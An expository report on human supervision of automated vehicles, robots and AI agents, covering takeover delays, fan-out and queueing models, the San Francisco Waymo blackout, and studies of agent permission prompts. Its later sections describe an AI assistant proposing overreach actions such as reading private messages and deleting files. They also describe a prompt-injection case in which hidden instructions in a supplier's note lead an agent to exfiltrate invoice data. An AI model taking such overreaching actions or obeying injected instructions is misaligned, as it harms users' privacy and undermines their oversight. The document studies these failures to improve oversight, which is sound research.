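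Carmakers have mostly responded by checking whether the driver is paying attention. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) used owners' videos to time the warnings of a Tesla from about 2017. The car first displayed a message to hold the wheel. It began beeping 15 seconds after the message and slowing down 30 seconds after it. At 70 mph, it would have travelled more than 900 metres before it began to slow. These timings describe only one old system. Touching the wheel is also weak evidence that a driver understands what is happening on the road.

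Cabrall and colleagues also sorted the advice in influential research on supervising automation into six approaches. About 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of information from the surroundings. Fewer than about 5% recommended eliminating the supervising role, although this is the only one of the six approaches that removes the source of the problem.

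### Too early or too late

Even an alert and skilled supervisor has to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this choice in air traffic control. Proposals at the time would have let aircraft choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions.

Dekker and Woods brought together four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, taught them the proposed rules, and gave them incidents to resolve on a drawing of a future radar screen. In one incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when an aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting to climb, and its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

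One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and might leave the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft could make things worse, because the pilots behind them would still be choosing their own paths. A general warning would have little content, since nobody knew what the silent pilots intended. One of the controllers finally asked whether they had to do anything at all.

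The controllers' options depended largely on when they stepped in. If they stepped in early, they couldn't tell which aircraft were in danger, so they had to restrict many of them with little evidence to justify it. If they waited for the evidence, they had to give detailed orders to a few aircraft in a situation that was already deteriorating.

An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to decide when it should go off. If a delivery vehicle alerts its supervisor whenever it has been stationary for 20 seconds, most alerts will come from ordinary queues. If the threshold is five minutes, the vehicle may have blocked an ambulance before anyone looks. Dekker and Woods distinguished a problem in air traffic from a problem that the aircraft are failing to handle, and only the second calls for a supervisor. A threshold on distance or traffic density detects the first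 kind much more easily than the second.

Experience may not teach supervisors when to take over. After a close call they tend to step in earlier, but stepping in early keeps them from seeing whether the system would have recovered without them. They may then gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another close call.

Dekker and Woods suggested that the machine should continuously show how much correction it is applying to stay on target, so that a supervisor can look into a growing difficulty before it becomes an emergency. This would help with the valve that keeps opening to compensate for a leak, but not with a machine that is wrong with high confidence, because such a machine shows no sign of difficulty.

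The study used six participants, a static display and rules not yet in use, so it can't show how often controllers would step in too late. But the participants did not agree on a course of action even though they had no hard time limit and more time to think than real traffic would have allowed. Their difficulty came from missing information, which faster reactions would not have supplied.

### Taking over through a delayed link

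A remote supervisor goes through the same steps with a signal delay, and may have been helping a different vehicle a moment earlier. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven driverless-vehicle companies how long a signal takes to travel one way between a vehicle and its remote staff. The reported averages ranged from 100 to about 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst. Zoox's worst case was 333, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds from the car to the person but 80 in the other direction.

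Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Tesla's omission is more serious because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

These are the distances a vehicle covers at a constant speed during various delays:

| Delay | At 10 mph | At 30 mph | At 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (low average for a link) | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 3 m |
| 0.3 seconds (high average for a link) | 1.3 m | 4 m | 9 m |
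| 0.5 seconds (worst reported for a link) | 2.2 m | 6.7 m | 16 m |
| 2.72 seconds (average takeover time) | 12 m | 36 m | 85 m |
| 10 seconds (a slow recovery) | 45 m | 134 m | 313 m |

At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 134 metres while a supervisor who needs ten seconds to recover does so, about 20 times the distance it covers during the worst link delay. Better networks alone can't make a remote takeover fast, because the supervisor accounts for most of the delay.

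But the link delays every correction, whereas recovery happens only once. With a delay of 0.3 seconds in each direction, a car at 30 mph moves another 8 metres before a remote driver sees the effect of turning the wheel. Drivers who don't wait to see the effect may turn too far and have to turn back, much like Bainbridge's novice operator, while those who wait have time for fewer corrections.

If the connection fails or becomes too slow, the cars often try to reach a safe state on their own, typically by pulling over. Senator Markey's office objected that this assumes the car can pull over without the guidance it has just lost.

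### What simulators leave out

Simulators let researchers test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but the results may not carry over to real roads. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It is hard to predict whether drivers will do better or worse on a real road, because the danger of a crash may make them pay closer attention but may also make them panic. Zhang, Hong and colleagues suspected that the drivers in their simulator made better decisions than they would have on a road, where movement and fear add to the mental load.

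Participants also know that something will happen. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request after 30 to 45 seconds of normal driving, and Merat and colleagues' drivers had all taken part in earlier studies of automation in the same simulator. An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce the effect of a year in which the car never needed help.

These driving experiments generally measure takeover time from the moment the car issues a takeover request. When a machine fails without detecting the fault, its supervisor gets no request and has to find the fault first. The measured times exclude that step, so for silent failures they are better read as a minimum.

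### When there is enough time

Takeover works best when the machine can wait for the supervisor, as the Colorado team's robot could in the fog. Bainbridge similarly argued that people can shut down an industrial process by hand if they can safely leave it for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

Warning and practice also help. Drivers in Merat and colleagues' study steered more steadily when the handover came at a predictable time. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of people woken from sleep, the car raised the seat and gave drivers 30 seconds to take over, with a tone every five seconds, before it stopped. This design gives people more time and still stops the car if they fail to take over.

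However, warnings have to be selective. In a follow-up study with eight people, Zhang, Hong and colleagues sounded three beeps only in situations where hurried drivers tended to choose badly. The drivers earned 79% of the best possible score, compared with 41% when the beeps came every time and 29% when there were none. Eight people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the result fits the common experience that people stop listening to an alarm that sounds all the time.

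Bainbridge thought that practice could help operators respond in time to faster failures, if they rehearsed their responses on a realistic simulator until they were automatic. This works for faults that trainers have foreseen, but for unfamiliar ones they can teach only general strategies. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Even a practised pilot may have to overcome automation that is still opposing their inputs.

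A machine can also give its supervisor more time by stopping itself before it calls for help. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 2.7 seconds and 18 metres. The supervisor can then take ten seconds or a minute to understand the scene before driving the car away. Tesla's speed limit for starting a remote takeover follows this pattern, although it hasn't prevented every crash.

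Under this arrangement, manual takeover depends on an automatic fallback, which isn't always safe or fast enough. Some industrial failures develop within seconds and without warning. For those, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

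## How many machines can one person help at once?

The number of machines one person can look after depends on how often each one needs help, how long the help takes, and whether the requests overlap. A driver in a takeover experiment has only one car to think about, but a remote supervisor may already be helping one vehicle when another needs help, and the second vehicle then has to wait.

### Fan-out

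Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working well again, including time spent understanding the problem. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run at once.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

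attention demand = IT / (IT + NT).

If one robot takes a fifth of a person's time, the person can run five. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explained the formula another way. While one robot runs by itself, the number of others the supervisor can help is that robot's neglect time divided by the interaction time. The formula then adds 1 to count the first robot.

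Suppose a delivery vehicle drives for ten minutes between problems and each problem takes 30 seconds to solve. The fan-out, or the number of vehicles one person can handle, is 600 / 30 + 1 = 21. If the vehicle needs help after two minutes, the fan-out is 5. When a person steers by hand, the neglect time (how long the vehicle can run unattended) is close to zero, so the fan-out is about 1.

A mixed fleet needs a stricter test, because each machine must run alone long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. If a drone can fly alone for two minutes and two ground robots each need 90 seconds of help, one person can't manage all three, however long the ground robots can run alone.

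A designer can also raise the fan-out just by making the robots slower. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, so a person can neglect it for longer, but it also gets less done.

### How well the formula predicts

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than they could use, and Olsen and Wood took the average number of robots in motion as the fan-out. One type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a path around the obstacles within range of its sensors.

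| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People could run more robots when the robots were smarter or the maze was easier, as the formula predicts. Olsen and Wood couldn't time people's thinking, so they calculated the effort of each interaction by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. The result was about the same for all three types of robot, which makes sense because the controls were identical. With a smaller screen, it differed between types, so the formula leaves something out.

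One attempt to measure neglect time, the time a robot can be left alone, failed because it involved letting a robot run until it got stuck. The result was much longer than people left robots alone in practice, since they redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short errands to robots they didn't trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, both overestimate it. Its model separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. A vehicle that could safely drive for an hour saves its supervisor little effort if the supervisor checks it every five minutes.

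The formula can also be too pessimistic. Crandall and colleagues measured how 13 people handled individual robots, used the results to predict how teams of three robots would perform, and then had 24 other people run the teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, people using robots that needed frequent instructions finished much sooner than predicted. They posted the robots in different areas and ignored any robot that had no target nearby, but a robotaxi company can't ignore a car that has stopped in traffic.

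Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026) timed people supervising inspection drones. Flying a drone by hand took about 38 seconds, replanning its route took 51, and relaunching it after charging took 5. Each drone needed one of these tasks about every 263 seconds. These times imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones, depending on the mix.

### Adding the wait

The basic formula assumes that help starts as soon as a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two delays. A machine may wait in a queue while the person helps another one (WQ), and it may wait because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help (WS). Their version is

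fan-out = NT / (IT + WQ + WS) + 1.

If the delivery vehicle waits 30 seconds in the queue and another 60 seconds before the supervisor notices it, the fan-out falls from 21 to 600 / (30 + 30 + 60) + 1 = 6.

Interaction time (IT) includes the time a person needs to regain context after switching machines. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this part separately, because mouse clicks show when someone selects a vehicle but not when they understand its situation.

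They tested the model on 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, though none had operated real unmanned aircraft. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one easier and one harder. Three people used each of four designs. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

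Waits averaged 82 seconds while the person worked on a problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds because the person hadn't noticed the problem. Failing to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the queue and the failures to notice cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut, 36%, was for the design that fired automatically, which left supervisors with the fewest routine tasks.

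The warnings of busy periods seem to have backfired in the harder session, where people who had them built up longer queues than people with the plain timeline. They spent their spare moments rearranging the schedule to prevent future problems and overlooked aircraft that needed help immediately. With only three people per design, the size of these differences is uncertain, but the study gives a good reason to measure how long supervisors take to notice a problem as well as how long they take to solve it.

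Cummings and Mitchell also cited several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A supervisor with 21 delivery vehicles would be busy all the time under the basic formula. Staying below 70% would limit the supervisor to 14 vehicles, even before allowing for any waiting.

### When every machine asks at once

Queues form well before a supervisor is busy all the time. In the simplest queueing model, one supervisor receives requests at random moments and the time needed for each varies widely. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before help begins is

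wait = IT × *u* / (1 − *u*).

With an interaction time of 30 seconds, machines wait 30 seconds on average when the supervisor is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70%, and four and a half minutes at 90%.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated how much help a group of robots would need while learning manual tasks. One robot practising with a test tube needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of running, so ten such robots would keep one person busy 31% of the time. The paper warns that this average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait. It suggests staggering the robots' practice periods so that fewer need help at once, but did not test this.

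A large shared team copes well with independent requests. Suppose 70 people serve 3,000 vehicles, each request takes 30 seconds, and each vehicle asks for help every two hours. The service time and request rate are invented. The team receives an average of 25 requests a minute and can answer 140. If the requests are independent, the team will rarely receive more than 40 in a minute.

Now suppose something makes every vehicle request help once every ten minutes, which is also an invented rate. The team, which was busy 18% of the time on an ordinary day, can still answer only 8,400 requests an hour, but the vehicles send 18,000. The queue grows by 160 requests a minute at first, then levels off because waiting vehicles don't send new requests. At that point, each vehicle spends about 11 minutes waiting and being helped for every 10 minutes of driving, so more than half the fleet is waiting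 at any moment.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, and their requests for confirmation formed a backlog.

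Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A single request may have seemed like a minor burden when the fleet was small, but the burden depends on how many other cars send requests at the same time.

City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. That is nearly twice the number of cars in the area, so SFCTA probably counted stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once.

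According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative had acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders.

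The phone line for first responders was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony in The Voice of San Francisco. The delay mattered because the callers knew which cars to move first, while a stalled car may not detect an ambulance stuck several vehicles behind it.

The published totals don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 11 p.m., they averaged about 640 an hour. Even if every crossing had needed five minutes of someone's time, 53 people could have handled that average rate. Waymo hasn't said how many people were working that day. Perhaps the requests came in short bursts, many cars sent more than one, or only part of the staff could answer.

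The queue may also have been badly managed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival might spend time on a car that can't move until they free the one in front. Smith suggested treating the fleet as a single system when deciding which cars to help first.

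Besides the software update about power cuts, Waymo told the March hearing about more training for the staff who answer the emergency line and a new system for ranking problems by urgency. The update removes one cause of simultaneous requests. After an earthquake, though, cars might request help with cracked roads and fallen cables, and data about power cuts wouldn't be useful for those.

Waymo cars were part of another traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, but the reported causes were different. Dozens became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, listed several causes, including the number of cars in the area. Barmann also reported that Uber,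 a competitor, blamed Waymo cars in a letter for some of the obstructions.

Remote staff may also have been overloaded that night, but answering requests faster wouldn't have recharged the cars or cleared the streets. The event is better evidence that a fleet can run short of tow trucks and road space at the same time. Later that month, the mayor asked the state for standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Federal standards proposed the same month are meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

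### The rate that companies don't publish

Missy Cummings, who co-developed the waiting-time model, said the blackout showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). To set a sensible staffing rule, a regulator would need to know how often the cars ask for help.

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff help the cars. His 14 questions also covered where those staff work, their qualifications, the delay in their connection to the cars, and cybersecurity. His office followed up with each company, but all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help. The office treated this as a sign that the cars may depend heavily on people, but a company could equally refuse because it wants to keep a low rate from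 its competitors.

Waymo disclosed that it has one person on duty for every 43 cars. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, the 70 or so people on duty include the team that handles crashes, so fewer may be free to answer ordinary questions.

It is impossible to tell from this ratio whether Waymo has enough staff. The share of time that they are busy is

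*u* = 43 × (time per request) / (time between one car's requests).

Waymo has not published either of the times on the right. The table uses three hypothetical service times to show how rarely each car would have to ask for help if 70 people were to keep up with the requests.

| Time per request | Shortest gap between a car's requests if staff are busy all the time | Shortest gap if staff are busy 70% of the time |
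|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 1 hour 26 minutes | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 5 hours 6 minutes |

Without the request rate, nobody outside the company can estimate how long a car usually waits for help, how many more cars the same staff could support, or whether the cars are becoming more independent. Staffing ratios alone are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company with fewer cars per staff member might have cars that need help much more often.

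An average rate wouldn't be enough either, since a single day like 20 December would barely change a yearly average. A regulator would learn more from the number of requests in the busiest ten minutes of the year and the longest waits for an answer.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, working out a solution and giving the command. Answering similar questions together, or batching, reduces the time spent on understanding. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand a junction and 10 to answer a question about it. Answering five cars separately takes 150 seconds, while answering them together takes 70. But the first car has to wait for the other four to ask, so batching suits parcel routes and software agents better than cars blocking a road.

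Ranking requests by potential harm helps when some delays are much more serious than others. Olsen and Goodrich considered three ways to choose the next robot. Taking the robots in turn requires no thought but may leave an urgent case waiting. Showing the supervisor everything allows a better choice, but choosing takes longer as the fleet grows. Software can instead estimate which robot needs attention most, but a poor estimate can be worse than taking turns. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even when the best decision is to abandon it.

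For robotaxis, the ranking also needs information from outside the car. If a fire crew calls to report that a robotaxi is blocking its engine, that car should move to the front of the queue, which requires a phone line with its own staff. Ranking doesn't let operators answer more requests, so less urgent cars wait longer and may become urgent while they wait.

One person can help more machines by giving many of them the same answer. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that sending a single command to several robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises the fan-out. In a blackout, one message telling every car to treat dark lights as four-way stops could replace thousands of separate confirmations. But during the San Francisco blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and the message would have been wrong there. Cars would still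 need to recognise such exceptions and ask about them.

Reserve staff can handle questions that have no common answer, but a reserve big enough for a blackout is expensive. Answering 18,000 requests an hour at 30 seconds each takes 150 people working nonstop, or about 214 if they are busy 70% of the time. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, those 214 people would be busy only 6% of the time and would probably be bored and inattentive. On-call staff cost less, but they have to start almost immediately because the queue builds up within minutes. A company can also reduce the number of requests by taking cars off the road, as Waymo did when it paused its service, but the cars need somewhere safe to park.

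Rotating people between supervision and other work is meant to keep them alert, and matters most if reviewers tire as quickly as they do in Turan's simulation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, along with training to recognise signs of fatigue, but they do not test either measure. At each change of shift, the new supervisor has to learn the state of every machine, so rotation makes more sense before a busy period than in the middle of one.

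A company could plant known faults in the stream of work to test whether supervisors are still paying attention. It could also measure how long they take to notice a problem, which was the largest source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. If supervisors catch 90 out of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The tests must never affect a real machine. Because they take up supervisors' time, the company should suspend them when the queue is long. The results will then describe supervisors on ordinary days, when overload is least likely to cause a missed error.

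## Does deciding at a higher level save effort without losing protection?

In the blocked-street example, deciding at a higher level saved the supervisor a lot of time, but the figures were invented. In experiments with people, higher-level decisions have improved results in some cases and let more unwanted actions through in others.

### Capture the flag

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, including Miller, had people supervise up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. The interface was a simple form of Playbook. People could direct the robots by hand, call plays that started a pattern of behaviour, or do both.

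In the first experiment, people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. Those with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and whether it could go to one robot or several. With four robots, people did better with the flexible interfaces, but with eight robots the advantage disappeared.

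A likely reason is that choosing a level is an extra decision. Before giving a command, the supervisor has to decide whether to call a play or direct a robot by hand, and which robots to include. Someone with eight robots has half as much time for each as someone with four, so a few seconds spent choosing may leave another robot waiting. The experiment did not isolate this cause, but its results suggest that designers should offer fewer choices as the fleet grows.

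"Manual" control in the RoboFlag experiments meant setting waypoints, the places a robot should drive to. The robots drove themselves even at this lowest level of control, so the experiments compared two kinds of higher-level intervention and provide little evidence about what happens when a person takes over the driving.

The machine could choose the level instead. Parasuraman et al., in *Adaptive Automation*, write that people have more work when they decide what to automate, but a system that decides for them is less predictable. In one of their simulations, people directed a drone and a ground robot, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. In one condition, software began identifying the drone's targets only if the person had noticed fewer than half the changes. With this rule, people noticed more changes than when the software started at a fixed point. In both conditions, they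 reported a lower workload than when they identified every target themselves.

That kind of help may come too late, because measuring a person's performance takes tens of seconds to many minutes. Parasuraman et al. also cautioned that nobody had yet shown whether the benefits of delegation persist under high workload and stress.

RoboFlag provides better evidence about effort and performance than about protection, because the research measured how often people won and how quickly. A play that sends a robot to the wrong place wastes some of the player's time, but a software agent that deletes the wrong file may do lasting damage.

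### Standing rules for a software agent

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested protection more directly. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, which included sorting email, travelling to an airport and finishing up after the trip.

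The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and referring the other ten to the person. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the actions fell into none of these categories and ran automatically for this group.

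| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 extra unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

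The rules cut the number of prompts by about two-fifths but did not reliably save time. People spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing the rules. On a second, similar day they would not have to write the rules again, so they might save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything. Yan expected the savings to build up this way but did not test a second day.

### Why the rules protected so little

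Most of the rules left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they still had to decide about those actions later.

The 35 people faced a total of 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts asking for approval, and people approved 133 of them. Users had therefore explicitly approved most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

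People with rules approved every one of the seven actions more often than people who had no rules and answered a prompt for everything:

| Overreach action | Approved when people reviewed every action | Approved after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
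| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Part of this difference comes from who received the prompts. Someone who felt strongly about private messages could set "never" and would not see that prompt, which left more lenient people in the right-hand column. But this can't explain the whole difference, because when we count actions that ran with or without a prompt, 60% of overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action.

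Haste doesn't obviously explain this either, since people with rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who approved everything, although the prompts for people with rules left out some routine actions. People with rules may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan did not ask why they approved. The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people more lenient.

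A smaller concern is that random assignment left the group with standing rules short of people, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. But among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between using rules and approving each action was even larger, at 25 points.

It is also debatable how much of the overreach was harmful. A person who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it even though the original task did not mention it. Yan therefore also compared outcomes with the wishes people had stated before the task. By that standard, standing rules did not differ reliably from automated review. But people's stated wishes were a poor guide to what they did later. In 56 cases, people were asked to approve an action after saying "never" to it as an example, and they approved it in 24.

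Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company that tests a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control could miss a large loss of protection.

### Experienced users commit, but often to "allow"

The people in Yan's study used an unfamiliar system for about 11 minutes. People who use agents every day behave differently. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic published data on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The default setting at the time required the user to approve each action.

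New users let about 20% of sessions run entirely on automatic approval, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

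Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy. New users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a form of higher-level supervision, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some of the shift may just be users changing a default setting they never liked.

These logs can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Suppose an agent makes four serious mistakes in 100 turns. A new user interrupts five times and stops three of the mistakes. An experienced user interrupts nine times, mostly to ask for a different page layout, and stops one. The experienced user would look like the more active supervisor in the log, despite stopping fewer mistakes. To measure protection, someone would have to count the mistakes in the turns that nobody interrupted.

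The two groups may also differ in more than experience. People who reach 750 sessions found the agent useful enough to keep using, and they may give it different work.

Users' settings provide more direct evidence about standing rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Some users allowed every command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off.

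Yan's participants had mostly refused to commit themselves, while many of these developers committed to rules that covered dangerous and harmless actions alike. Both groups ended up with rules that gave little protection.

### Approval fatigue

The usual explanation for such broad rules is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

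A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had an outside company pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which was set up not to run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

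Even early in a session, the testers caught a smaller share than the most tired reviewer in Turan's simulation. They had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. But prompts that even fresh reviewers approve five times out of six seem unlikely to be a strong safeguard.

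An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would have stopped 943.

Anthropic, which sells the product, used the results to justify making the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. When the check blocks a command, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

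Anthropic also found serious unintended harm less often in sessions with the automated check than in those with manual approval (2.4% compared with 6.3%). This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only sessions that a safety system had flagged and because users chose their own settings.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the software's accuracy in raising it. In Yan's study, the automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the person, and people still approved 46% of them. If a check instead refuses the action and makes the agent find another way, a tired person has no chance to approve it. But a wrong refusal delays the agent or stops useful work.

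Users of Claude Code pay more attention when they decide at a higher level. They reject 39% of the plans submitted for approval but only 3% of single actions. A plan describes a purpose that users can compare with their own, whereas a single command may mean little by itself. This supports asking people about plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers. An agent can also carry out an approved plan with a dangerous command that the plan didn't mention.

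### Showing what an approval would do

Sometimes an action looks harmless even to an attentive reviewer because the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks permission to send the auditor this file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

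The team designed a prompt that states the consequence of the action. It shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file contains data from the raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind that statement. These records come from a separate monitor that tracks the source of each file's contents, so the prompt does not depend on the agent's own account. The user then judges whether the action breaks the restriction.

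Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
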